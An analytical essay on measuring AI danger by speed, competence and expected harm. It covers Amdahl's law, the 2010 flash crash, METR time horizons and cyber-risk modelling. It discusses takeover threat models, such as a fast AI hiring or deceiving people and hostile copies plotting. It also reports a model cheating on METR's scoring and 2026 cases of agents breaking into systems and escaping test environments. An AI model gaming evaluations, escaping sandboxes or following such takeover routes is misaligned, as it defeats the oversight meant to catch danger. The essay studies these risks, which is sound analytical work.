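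The factor of ten million is also hard to defend, because one switch of a transistor does much less than one firing of a neuron. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares allow 1,000 transistor operations for each neural firing, which reduces the advantage to 10,000. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book, argues that even this allowance is generous, because only operations that must happen one after another slow a machine down. If simulating a neuron takes a million operations that can happen at once, the simulation needs more hardware but doesn't take longer. This seems right, but the supplement acknowledges that scientists don't agree on how many transistors it would take to simulate a neuron "choosing" whether to fire.

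Existing AI systems are a better guide to AI's speed than transistors are. The figures from METR, GDPval and Dario Amodei range from several times to 100 times human speed. Nobody has shown a system doing a broad range of human work 10,000 times faster than people do, let alone ten million times.

Even a system only 100 times as fast as a person could do almost nine months of continuous thinking between five o'clock on Friday and nine o'clock on Monday. People would seem to it more like slow correspondents than like plants, since a reply that took a person one minute would seem to take more than an hour and a half. The system could get a lot done between messages, but people could still interrupt it.

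### *That Alien Message*

Yudkowsky had already reversed the roles in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), in which humans are the fast minds. The stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern that turns out to encode a picture. Another picture arrives every ten years, and physicists use the time between them to work out the laws of the world the pictures show. They eventually realise that humanity is living in a simulation, on a computer belonging to aliens who think much more slowly and are not very intelligent.

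The humans learn about the aliens' psychology, pretend to be stupid, and talk them into providing internet access. They then work out the alien equivalent of protein folding and pay an alien to mix some vials that arrive in the mail. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better machines. This takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens, who never suspect anything.

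The story makes it easier to imagine how a mind with no body could get its way with people who control everything physical. It is weaker as an argument for speed. The humans are about 60 billion times faster than the aliens, a ratio thousands of times larger than even Critch's figure. They are also much more intelligent, which is part of Yudkowsky's point. Speed without intelligence might have achieved little, as the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge suggested with the example of a dog's mind running very fast.

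The humans also learn a surprising amount from a few pictures, because they have years to think about each one. This suggests that a fast thinker might need fewer experiments than a slow one. It is hard to say how many fewer, and we can't estimate it from the story, because Yudkowsky decided how easy the aliens' physics would be.

### Physical bottlenecks

The main objection to all of this is that thinking is only part of most jobs. Cells in a laboratory take as long to grow for a fast mind as for a slow one, and so does concrete to set. A mind that wants help from people also has to wait for them to answer. If f is the share of a job that has to run at human or physical speed, and the mind doing the rest is k times faster than a person, then the whole job gets done faster by a factor of

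speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component will speed up a program. Suppose a job takes a person 100 hours, five of which are spent waiting for a laboratory machine. A mind 100 times faster does the other 95 hours of work in 57 minutes, so the whole job takes just under six hours and is finished about 17 times faster. No mind could finish it more than 20 times faster, because the five-hour wait would remain however fast the mind worked.

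| Share of the job at human or physical speed | Speedup with a mind 100 times faster | Speedup with a mind 10 million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 1,000 |

If more than a tiny share of a job is slow, it makes little difference whether the mind is 100 times faster than a person or ten million times faster. So the share of slow work matters more than the dispute over transistors and neurons. That share is tiny for trading on an electronic exchange or searching software for security flaws, but large for building a factory or testing a drug.

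A fast mind also can't easily make its machines move faster. The kinetic energy of an object rises with the square of its speed, so a drone flying 100 times faster would need at least 10,000 times the energy, and existing drones would fall apart long before reaching that speed. But an AI system that took control of a military drone could save some time by not waiting for a human operator to approve each shot.

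### Getting round the slow parts

One reply from defenders of the speed argument is that the formula limits how quickly a single job gets done, but not how many jobs a system can do at once. Persuading somebody on the telephone may take half an hour no matter how fast the caller thinks. A fast system with enough phone lines could persuade a thousand people in the same half hour, giving each its full attention, and could hire some of them to do physical work.

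This might help a fraudster more than a conspirator. A system that needed to keep its plans secret would risk exposure with every new conversation. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting something suspicious, the chance that none of a thousand people did so would be about one in 23,000. One report might not stop the plan, since plenty of human swindlers keep going after many complaints.

A second reply is that fast thinkers can avoid careless errors. For a system 100 times faster than a person, a two-second pause in a conversation lasts over three minutes. It could use that time to check a fact and consider how the other person might react, and its answer would still seem immediate. This would remove the mistakes people make when they are tired or in a hurry, but not those that come from misunderstanding the subject.

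The third reply is that the bottleneck gives firms a reason to remove people. Suppose that in the 100-hour job, getting a manager's approval takes four of the five slow hours and the laboratory machine takes one. Skipping the approval saves 4% of the time when a human does the work, but about two thirds when a mind 100 times faster does it, because the job falls from just under six hours to just under two. The manager is as quick and useful as before, but the firm now has a much stronger reason to do without the manager, especially if a competitor has already done so.

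This is probably the best of the replies, because it doesn't assume that the system deceives anyone or wants anything. People would give up control themselves, one approval at a time, because keeping it had become so burdensome.

### Faster defence

AI could also help defenders detect and respond to threats faster, as AI Impacts acknowledges. If attacks and responses both become fifty times faster, the damage done before correction stays the same. Banks already rely on software to block suspicious card payments, because no employee could check each payment before it went through.

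Working faster helps a defender less when more of the job consists of slow steps. Checking a repair to a hospital's software may take far longer than writing it, and courts and legislatures have even more slow steps, many of them slow on purpose. An attacker can skip most such precautions, so the same increase in working speed may help the attacker more.

Automatic defence also doesn't restore people's role in events. It may well prevent the harm, which is what most people care about, but only if the defensive systems work as intended. When they don't, people face the same problem of noticing and correcting a mistake in time.

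### The flash crash of 2010

Fast systems of very low competence have already caused serious trouble in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The staffs of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published a report on the crash that September, and *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes it at length.

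At 2:32 in the afternoon, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used a program set to target sales of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. The program therefore sold faster when trading increased, even if trading increased because the market was falling.

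High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts at first. Kirilenko and colleagues found from trading records that these firms made the crash worse but did not cause it. Their computers took the last contracts on offer at the best prices before slower traders could react, which pushed the price further in the direction it was already moving. The E-Mini fell by 5.1% in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, outstanding buy orders had dropped to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

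At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. Many individual shares kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades took place at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40. By 3:08 most prices were back to sensible levels.

None of this took much intelligence. The selling program followed a rule a clerk could have applied with a calculator, though a clerk might have stopped to ask why the price was collapsing. The crash is good evidence that speed can cause harm without competence, but the harm was economic and mostly brief. Kirilenko and colleagues think such events probably have little effect on how well markets allocate money and risk.

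It is also good evidence for automatic defence. At Zheng and Meister's rate, a person can use about 50 bits of information in five seconds, far too little to work out why a market is falling. The pause worked because the exchange had chosen the rule in advance. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more such short pauses, each followed by an orderly reopening, because a pause makes traders coordinate instead of racing to get ahead of one another.

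A joint advisory committee to the regulators agreed that the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short if major news were moving the market, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. An exchange can choose a longer pause because every order for its contracts goes through its computers. Nobody has similar control over malicious software that has already spread to thousands of companies, or over a new weapon that several countries are building at once.

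## The case for competence

The selling program in the flash crash could only sell futures contracts. Running it a thousand times faster or giving a million people a copy might have caused a worse crash, but no number of copies at any speed would have designed a virus.

People who measure AI by competence think catastrophes depend on steps that a system below a certain level of competence can't do, however cheap or fast it is. A plan to kill millions of people, or to take over a country and keep it, probably contains a few such steps. The danger stays low until some system can do them, and then may rise quickly because the rest of the plan was already easy.

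### Vinge's dog

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, described two ways a machine might surpass people. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind much like a person's that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" is a better mind, though Vinge admitted that it is hard to say what one would be like. To show that these differ, he imagined speeding up a dog and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Running the dog's mind a million times faster would fit those thousand years into less than nine hours, but it would not give the dog new abilities such as long division.

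Vinge thought weak superhumanity could still be dangerous. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Every minute the captors spent on a decision would give the prisoner almost two years to plan, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would get out. But the extra time helps only because a person, unlike the dog, can already plan an escape.

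The example suggests that there is a threshold somewhere between dogs and people, but not that there is another one above people. Humans can write things down, build instruments and check each other's work, so perhaps enough people with enough time could work out anything that a better mind could, and the better mind would only do it faster.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* tries to fill this gap. Elephants and whales have bigger brains than people, probably with more raw computing power, but they don't have mathematics. Some people who otherwise think normally are unable to recognise faces from birth. Bostrom concludes that many mental abilities depend on having the right circuits, which extra general brainpower doesn't replace. Human brains probably lack the circuits for some other possible abilities, and a machine that had them would be a quality superintelligence. Bostrom also doubts that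 quantity can always replace quality. Marcel Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* more or less alone, and an office full of mediocre writers might never have produced anything as good.

This seems plausible, but it is hard to test, since nobody can list the abilities that people have never had.

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, apply the idea to a conflict between people and machines. They compare us to the Aztecs when Spanish soldiers arrived with guns. Even a clever and brave Aztec warrior had no reason to expect that a stick could kill somebody from across a field. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would probably win in a way people wouldn't see coming, most likely by using parts of science we understand poorly, such as how cells and brains work. For that reason, they are reluctant to rest their case on any one story of how it would happen.

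Guns only partly explain the Spanish victory, however. The Spanish also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population. The comparison also doesn't help much in deciding which real systems are dangerous, because it is about a mind whose abilities we can't describe.

### One weak step

The argument for competence doesn't need a superintelligence. It works for any plan that has several steps, all of them necessary. If p₁ is the chance that the first step succeeds, p₂ the chance that the second succeeds once the first has, and so on, then

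chance that the plan succeeds = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a plan has five steps, and an AI system has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four but a 0.1% chance of completing the fifth. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is then 0.9⁴ × 0.001, or about one in 1,500. The table shows how different improvements would change that chance.

| Improvement to the system | Chance that the plan succeeds |
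|---|---|
| None | 0.07% |
| The four easy steps cost nothing and take no time | 0.07% |
| The four easy steps always succeed | 0.1% |
| The hard step succeeds 1% of the time | 0.7% |
| The hard step succeeds half the time | 33% |

Perfecting a step that succeeds with probability p multiplies the whole plan's chance of success by 1/p. That factor is 1.1 for one of the easy steps and 1,000 for the hard one. So a company could make its model a hundred times cheaper without changing this particular danger, while releasing a model slightly better at the fifth step could make the danger ten times greater.

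A plan can also fail when none of its steps is very weak. If each of twenty steps works 90% of the time, all twenty succeed only 12% of the time. If each works 99% of the time, all twenty succeed 82% of the time. A small improvement in the reliability of each step can therefore make a long plan much more likely to succeed.

The formula describes one attempt at one plan, but real attackers may be able to try again or use other methods. If the system could try the fifth step a thousand times, each with an independent 0.1% chance of success, it would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The same goes for an attacker with many different ways of doing the hard step. The argument is most convincing when a failed attempt is expensive or alerts the police, or when the chance of success really is zero.

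A person can also supply the missing step. An experienced virologist may need no help in the laboratory but a lot of help with computers, and a programmer may need the opposite. The level of competence at which a system becomes dangerous therefore depends on who is using it. A developer who argues that a model is safe because it does one step badly would have to show that the plan needs that step and that the people who might attempt the plan can't do it themselves.

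### How hard a task can AI do now?

The best-known evidence on competence is METR's time horizon, which has grown very quickly. Fithian gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. GPT-6 Astra was among the models that had reached a working week by November 2026, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal. A 40-hour week is just over nine doublings from GPT-4's 4 minutes.

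Even specialists have found this progress hard to predict. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with only about a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March she thought that forecast was much too low.

However, the individual numbers are very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR wrote that the team really means it when it calls the measurement "extremely noisy". Testers can't determine what a system can do unless it fails some of their tasks, and Understanding AI explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had.

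METR warned about measurements above 16 hours because it had too few long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks it was using then took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR noted in March that none took more than 30 hours. A horizon of 40 hours on those tasks would have been an extrapolation. Horizons also depend on the choice of curve. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons to as much as double.

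The longer tasks that METR added in November help with this, but paying professionals to spend weeks on a test is expensive, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. In the older set, 29% were. ErnestScribbler calculated that if the human times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

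Cheating causes even larger differences. According to Metavert, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the tasks when METR tested it in June. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. It also isn't obvious which one matters most for safety. A system that tricks the scoring program hasn't done the task, but finding the trick may take skill that could also help it get past other kinds of safeguard.

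Still, these errors look less serious if the main question is when AI will reach a dangerous level. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a horizon that is wrong by a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by a little over four months. An error in the doubling time would matter more, because its effect grows with every year of the forecast. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over two years, the first rate multiplies the horizon by about 100 and the second by about 300.

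The November update by Kinniment and colleagues also covers work that calls for judgment. In one task, models had to design a new AI evaluation that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are getting better at the design task, where Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" and every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". But METR has only a few tasks like these, so it is hard to say how fast models are improving. If a dangerous plan depends on choosing a good line of research, that choice could remain the plan's weak point for some time after the software work has become easy.

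### The Jacobian counterexample

Mathematics provides an example of a step that cheap attempts alone would almost certainly not have managed. The Jacobian conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns polynomial maps. In three dimensions, such a map turns three numbers, x, y and z, into three new ones, using a formula such as x + y²z for each. Its Jacobian determinant describes how much it stretches or squeezes volumes near each point. If the determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, then two different inputs close enough to any given point never give the same output, so the map can be reversed there. The conjecture was that a single polynomial map would then reverse the original one everywhere.

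Many people wrongly thought they had proved the Jacobian conjecture. In 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable showed that it is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force was highly unlikely to find it.

Checking a counterexample takes little more than working out the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, which means the map has no inverse. But finding one by trying every map is hopeless. Three polynomials of degree five in three variables have 168 coefficients. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be 3¹⁶⁸ maps to try, or about 10⁸⁰. A billion computers that had each tested a billion maps a second since the Big Bang would have covered less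 than one in 10⁴⁴ of them. Fable must have had some way of telling which maps were worth testing.

Nobody managed this step for 87 years, and then a model did. It is harder to say whether Fable was more like Vinge's fast mind or his better one. A mathematician with the same idea could have found the same map, and perhaps few people had looked seriously for a counterexample to something they hoped to prove. The result also comes from a field where a model can check quickly and for certain whether an idea works, which is rarely possible with a plan to overthrow a government.

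It also exposes a limit of METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people. A task that no person has ever finished has no place on that scale, so the scale might not show strong superhumanity if it arrived.

### Tidy tests and messy work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and most have an answer that a program can check. Critics say this makes AI systems look much more competent than they are at real work. METR agrees its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when somebody judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

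Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google had published about how their employees use AI. According to the figures that Faisal quotes, the horizon on real work at an 80% success rate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times longer for OpenAI (roughly nine hours) and 41 times longer for Google (roughly six hours). Naam also argues that the gap is widening.

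Some of that gap may not be real. The longer horizons are extrapolations from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, not measurements by METR. Naam's list of criticisms also includes the possibility that some of the tasks employees give an AI are impossible. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, no system could ever do better than 80%, and its 80% horizon would shrink to nothing however good it was. A smaller share would still shorten the horizon a lot, because the system would have to be nearly perfect on the rest. Using METR's curve, and assuming that the 80% horizon is normally a fifth of the 50% horizon, 15% impossible tasks would make the 80% horizon look five times too short. With 19%, it would look 32 times too short, which is almost the whole gap at OpenAI. A comparison at 50% success would be much less sensitive to impossible tasks.

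The basic criticism still holds, though, because other evidence supports it. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. Hong (2026) adds in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the six models that fell short in Epoch AI's office trial included the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

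How reassuring this is depends on the plan. Most imaginable takeovers would be very messy because people would notice and fight back, so a system that struggles with office work probably isn't ready for one. An attack on a computer network is closer to METR's tasks, because the attacker can usually tell at once whether a step has worked. An attacker can also leave the messy parts to people. A group planning an attack may accept a much lower success rate than a firm would, if it can survive the failures.

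### Hard for whom?

AI systems and people don't always struggle with the same tasks. Signs of this include Fithian's finding that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, and the huge differences between fields. A model that can refute an old conjecture might still get stuck on a web form that a teenager could fill in. Under the product formula, this looks quite reassuring, because the weak step in an AI's plan could be one that no human would consider difficult.

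There are two reasons not to rely on this too much. First, people are usually available to do the easy things, so a criminal who uses an AI system can fill in the form. Second, even a system acting alone could hire somebody, as the humans did in *That Alien Message*.

The other reason is that society's protections also depend on what people find hard. A recipe for a poison may be safe in a library if very few readers have the training to follow it, and a flaw in a program may do no harm for twenty years because finding it would take an expert several months. When a machine can do such a task easily, the protection disappears, even if the machine is very bad at other tasks. A scale based on human difficulty is therefore fairly sensible for this purpose, though a single average is less so, because an attacker will use whatever the system does best.

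### Grace's objection

Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, doubts that being more capable than any person would be enough for an AI system to overpower humanity. In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, she suggests asking how much thinking goes towards each goal. If far more thinking goes into what people want than into what a hostile AI system wants, people will probably get their way, even if the system is cleverer than any one of them. One of the interviewers said that the people who have tried to take over the world weren't less intelligent than everybody else, but were far outnumbered by people who didn't want them to succeed.

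Grace also points out that people will have AI tools of their own. Someone using these tools may be less efficient than a system with the same abilities built in, but perhaps not by much, and some of the tools could watch for dangerous systems. A hostile system may also have to spend most of its time being useful, because otherwise nobody would pay to run it. If a million hostile copies spent 95% of their time working for customers, the equivalent of 950,000 copies would be working for the people they were plotting against, and only 50,000 would be plotting.

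Her other example is the corporation. A large company can do more than any individual and mostly pursues profit, which isn't the same as what people value, but companies haven't destroyed humanity. An argument that anything smarter than people with the wrong goals will destroy them would seem to apply to companies as well. (Grace does consider the possibility that companies are destroying humanity, only very slowly.)

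These comparisons are strongest when the two sides have similar abilities. A company consists of people, so it can't take a step that no group of people could take, and any employee can refuse or call a journalist. Adding up hours of thought also stops working if only one side can do the step that matters. For example, a hundred hours of a dog's thinking can't be compared with one hour of a person's if the problem is long division.

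But if the most capable systems are working for people, then people have that level of ability on their side too, and Grace's comparison of numbers becomes relevant again. Much then depends on whether the best systems would go wrong separately or together. Ten models from ten developers might have different faults, so if one went wrong, the other nine could help to catch it. A million copies of one model would probably all have the same fault, and if that model were well ahead of every other, people would have no equally capable system to help them stop it.

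The value of greater intelligence also depends on the contest. In noughts and crosses, a superintelligence could only draw with a careful ten-year-old. In chess, a good program beats the world champion almost every time. War, politics and biology are almost certainly more like chess, but they involve much more luck and missing information than either game, and nobody knows how far it is possible to surpass the best humans at them.

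Grace doesn't think any of these points is decisive. When she last worked through the numbers, she put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 19%, and by the time of the interview she thought her estimate might have gone up.

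## The case for measuring expected harm instead

Two copies of the same AI model cost the same to run, work at the same speed and can do the same tasks. But if one copy drafts letters on an offline laptop and the other controls a city's water pumps, a mistake by the second could do far more harm. Cost, speed and competence leave out who can use a system, what it has access to, and how well other people can protect themselves.

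Some people respond by trying to estimate the harm itself. Others agree that the danger depends on circumstances but doubt that anyone can usefully quantify it.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the doubters. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. Those technologies changed society enormously, but the changes took decades and people stayed in control.

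"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which it defines as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. Likewise, a very capable AI system would have little power if nobody let it act on anything important.

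Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep rising. In their account, people lose control only if capable systems first gain a lot of power and then use it against human interests. Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can stop such systems gaining power, so they try to give the systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the power. For example, designers can give a program access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, or have it stop automatically when something passes a set limit.

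They don't want a person to approve every action, because they think the person would start approving without checking, or the firm would lose business to a less careful rival. This is similar to the worry about disappearing approvals in the case for speed, but they believe auditing, monitoring and occasional intervention can keep people in control.

### How institutions slow AI down

A laboratory can invent a better AI method quickly, but somebody still has to turn it into a product, and people have to change how they work before the product makes much difference. Narayanan and Kapoor think these later stages will take decades, especially where mistakes have serious consequences.

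One of their examples is a tool from the hospital software company Epic that predicted which patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat the sepsis. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to go slowly.

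Practice also takes longer in the real world. The program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but they took over two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people. Electricity took even longer, doing little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The large gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

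In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expected in November that people and organisations would limit the pace of change more than AI's capabilities would. They also called for much more work on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb shocks.

### Answers to the three earlier cases

Supporters of measuring expected harm can answer the case for cost by pointing out that a cheap attack is profitable only if it gets through. With AI, the fraudster in the earlier example spent $200 on each success and made $5,000 from it. If email companies blocked 99% of those messages, each success would cost $20,000 and the scam would lose money again, even though the AI was just as cheap. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on email filters and web browsers for protection, rather than on the AI model, because a model that writes a persuasive email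 often lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster.

They answer the case for speed by arguing that most work doesn't depend on fast reactions. Where it does, as in a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people control the rest. They also mention the automatic pauses that regulators brought in after the flash crash.

They think that tests exaggerate AI's competence. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam rewards memorised knowledge, which language models are best at, and tests few of the skills that lawyers use at work. Defenders can also make a plan's steps harder. If a biological weapon needs a certain ingredient, a check that stops nine in ten would-be buyers cuts the plan's chance of success by 90%, however good the AI is at designing the weapon.

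Narayanan and Kapoor add, much as Grace does, that AI should be compared with people who have AI tools. They doubt, for example, that AI could forecast elections much better than such people, because luck limits how accurate any forecast can be. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, replied that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to expect them to be near the limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they meant trained teams with good data and software, whose abilities don't depend only on biology.

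### What slow adoption doesn't slow

People who expect rapid change can accept that hospitals and factories will be slow to adopt AI. But slow adoption can also delay defences, while attackers can skip the precautions that slow institutions down. A hospital that takes ten years to trust an AI diagnosis may take nearly as long to trust an AI system that rewrites its security software.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI often helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can search their own software for flaws and fix them before anyone attacks. Google has used language models to do this for open-source software. This argument seems good for companies that can repair their software quickly, but weaker for a small hospital.

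A second problem is that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to cause harm when people deploy it, not while companies are developing it. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, mentions several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. Reuters reported in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases in which agents got out of test environments. Slow adoption does not protect against a system that does damage before it has any customers. But the incidents also support Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on access, since an agent without internet access could not have broken into anything online.

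The most serious challenge comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones. A company that used its own AI for research wouldn't have to wait for the rest of the economy. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* in November that superintelligent AI researchers, or even systems capable of overthrowing governments, might or might not arrive within a year.

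In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. A more capable AI still has to wait for a clinical trial. But they admitted in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defended the framework "unless and until" something like it causes a sudden break with past trends. In a note on Anthropic's research figures, he wrote that the balance between people and AI could fail under full recursive self-improvement, and that regulators would do better to target it than to set thresholds for computing or harm.

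This concession is important because if a system that can do all of AI research could upset the balance, then competence at that one kind of work is a warning sign, even if the system has no customers and little power.

### Three kinds of threshold

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to estimating expected harm. They argue that a sound probability comes either from a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or from a precise model, as in poker. They think AI risk has neither, so forecasters give personal judgments that often differ by factors of ten or more. They would rather compare the strength of attack and defence in each field, and choose policies that help whichever forecast turns out to be right.

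In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung agree that the estimates are very unreliable, but still want companies to say how much risk they would accept. They distinguish three kinds of threshold at which a developer might have to take extra precautions.

A compute threshold is based on how much computing went into training a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts stricter rules on general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Developers can measure this easily and predict it before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, which is a better guide to danger, and testers can still check it fairly well.

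A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. An example would be a rule that a model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. Other industries already have such limits. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

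Koessler and colleagues call risk thresholds more principled because such thresholds refer directly to what people want to avoid. A risk threshold could distinguish the copy on the laptop from the copy at the waterworks, which a capability threshold would treat alike. It would also let a company compare the risks of hacking and biological weapons on one scale and spend its safety budget where it would prevent the most harm. And a company that sets the limit in advance will find it harder to persuade itself later that the risk it has found is acceptable.

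The main difficulty is telling whether a model exceeds the limit. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to produce a low estimate, and somebody has to decide how much harm the model's benefits would justify. So Koessler and colleagues recommend that the company decide how much risk is acceptable, work out roughly which capabilities would make a model exceed that level, and set a capability threshold there. The company would then rely mainly on that threshold when deciding whether to release a model.

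### From a hacking test to a sum of money

The indirect method needs some way of getting from capability to risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to build one for nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from amateur fraud to espionage by the most capable governments. For each they estimated

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

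To calculate each attack's chance of success, they split the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 things hackers try to do, such as getting into a network, moving between its machines and copying data out. They then multiplied together the chances of success for the essential steps, as in the case for competence.

Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year at an attack with five steps, and each step works 55% of the time. About 5% of the attempts succeed, or roughly 100 a year. If each success does $200,000 of damage, the total is about $20 million. Now suppose AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attempts to 25 each, the chance of completing each step to 60% and the damage to $220,000. The total rises to about $51 million, although no input has risen by more than 25%.

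Murray and colleagues first used past cases and figures from police, government agencies and security companies to build a baseline in which AI gives attackers no real help. To add AI, they measured its hacking ability with two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders for finding them. It has no reliable ranking by difficulty, so language models ranked the tasks and a security expert checked part of the ranking.

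In the calculation, a system's ability is the hardest task it can solve in a single try. The team picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they asked experts to estimate ten quantities, such as the number of attackers and how often they would get into a network, if attackers had an AI system that could solve that task and all the easier ones. For each quantity, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. This made 50 sets of numbers per expert. The experts then discussed their answers as a group and revised them.

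The team combined the answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which uncertain quantities depend on which others. The arrows run from the hardest task solved to the attack steps and the other quantities, and from those to the total damage. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible losses and the probability of each part of that range.

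### What the estimates rest on

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a system that could solve everything in both benchmarks. With the late-2025 AI, losses rose the most from amateur phishing, in which fraudsters send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause of change. This is a little surprising if one expects cheap AI to matter mainly by letting criminals try more often.

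The estimates fell for government espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock or steal a victim's files and demand payment. Part of the drop probably comes from the method, because the baseline ranges included a small chance of very large values, which raised their averages, and the later estimates often left those values out.

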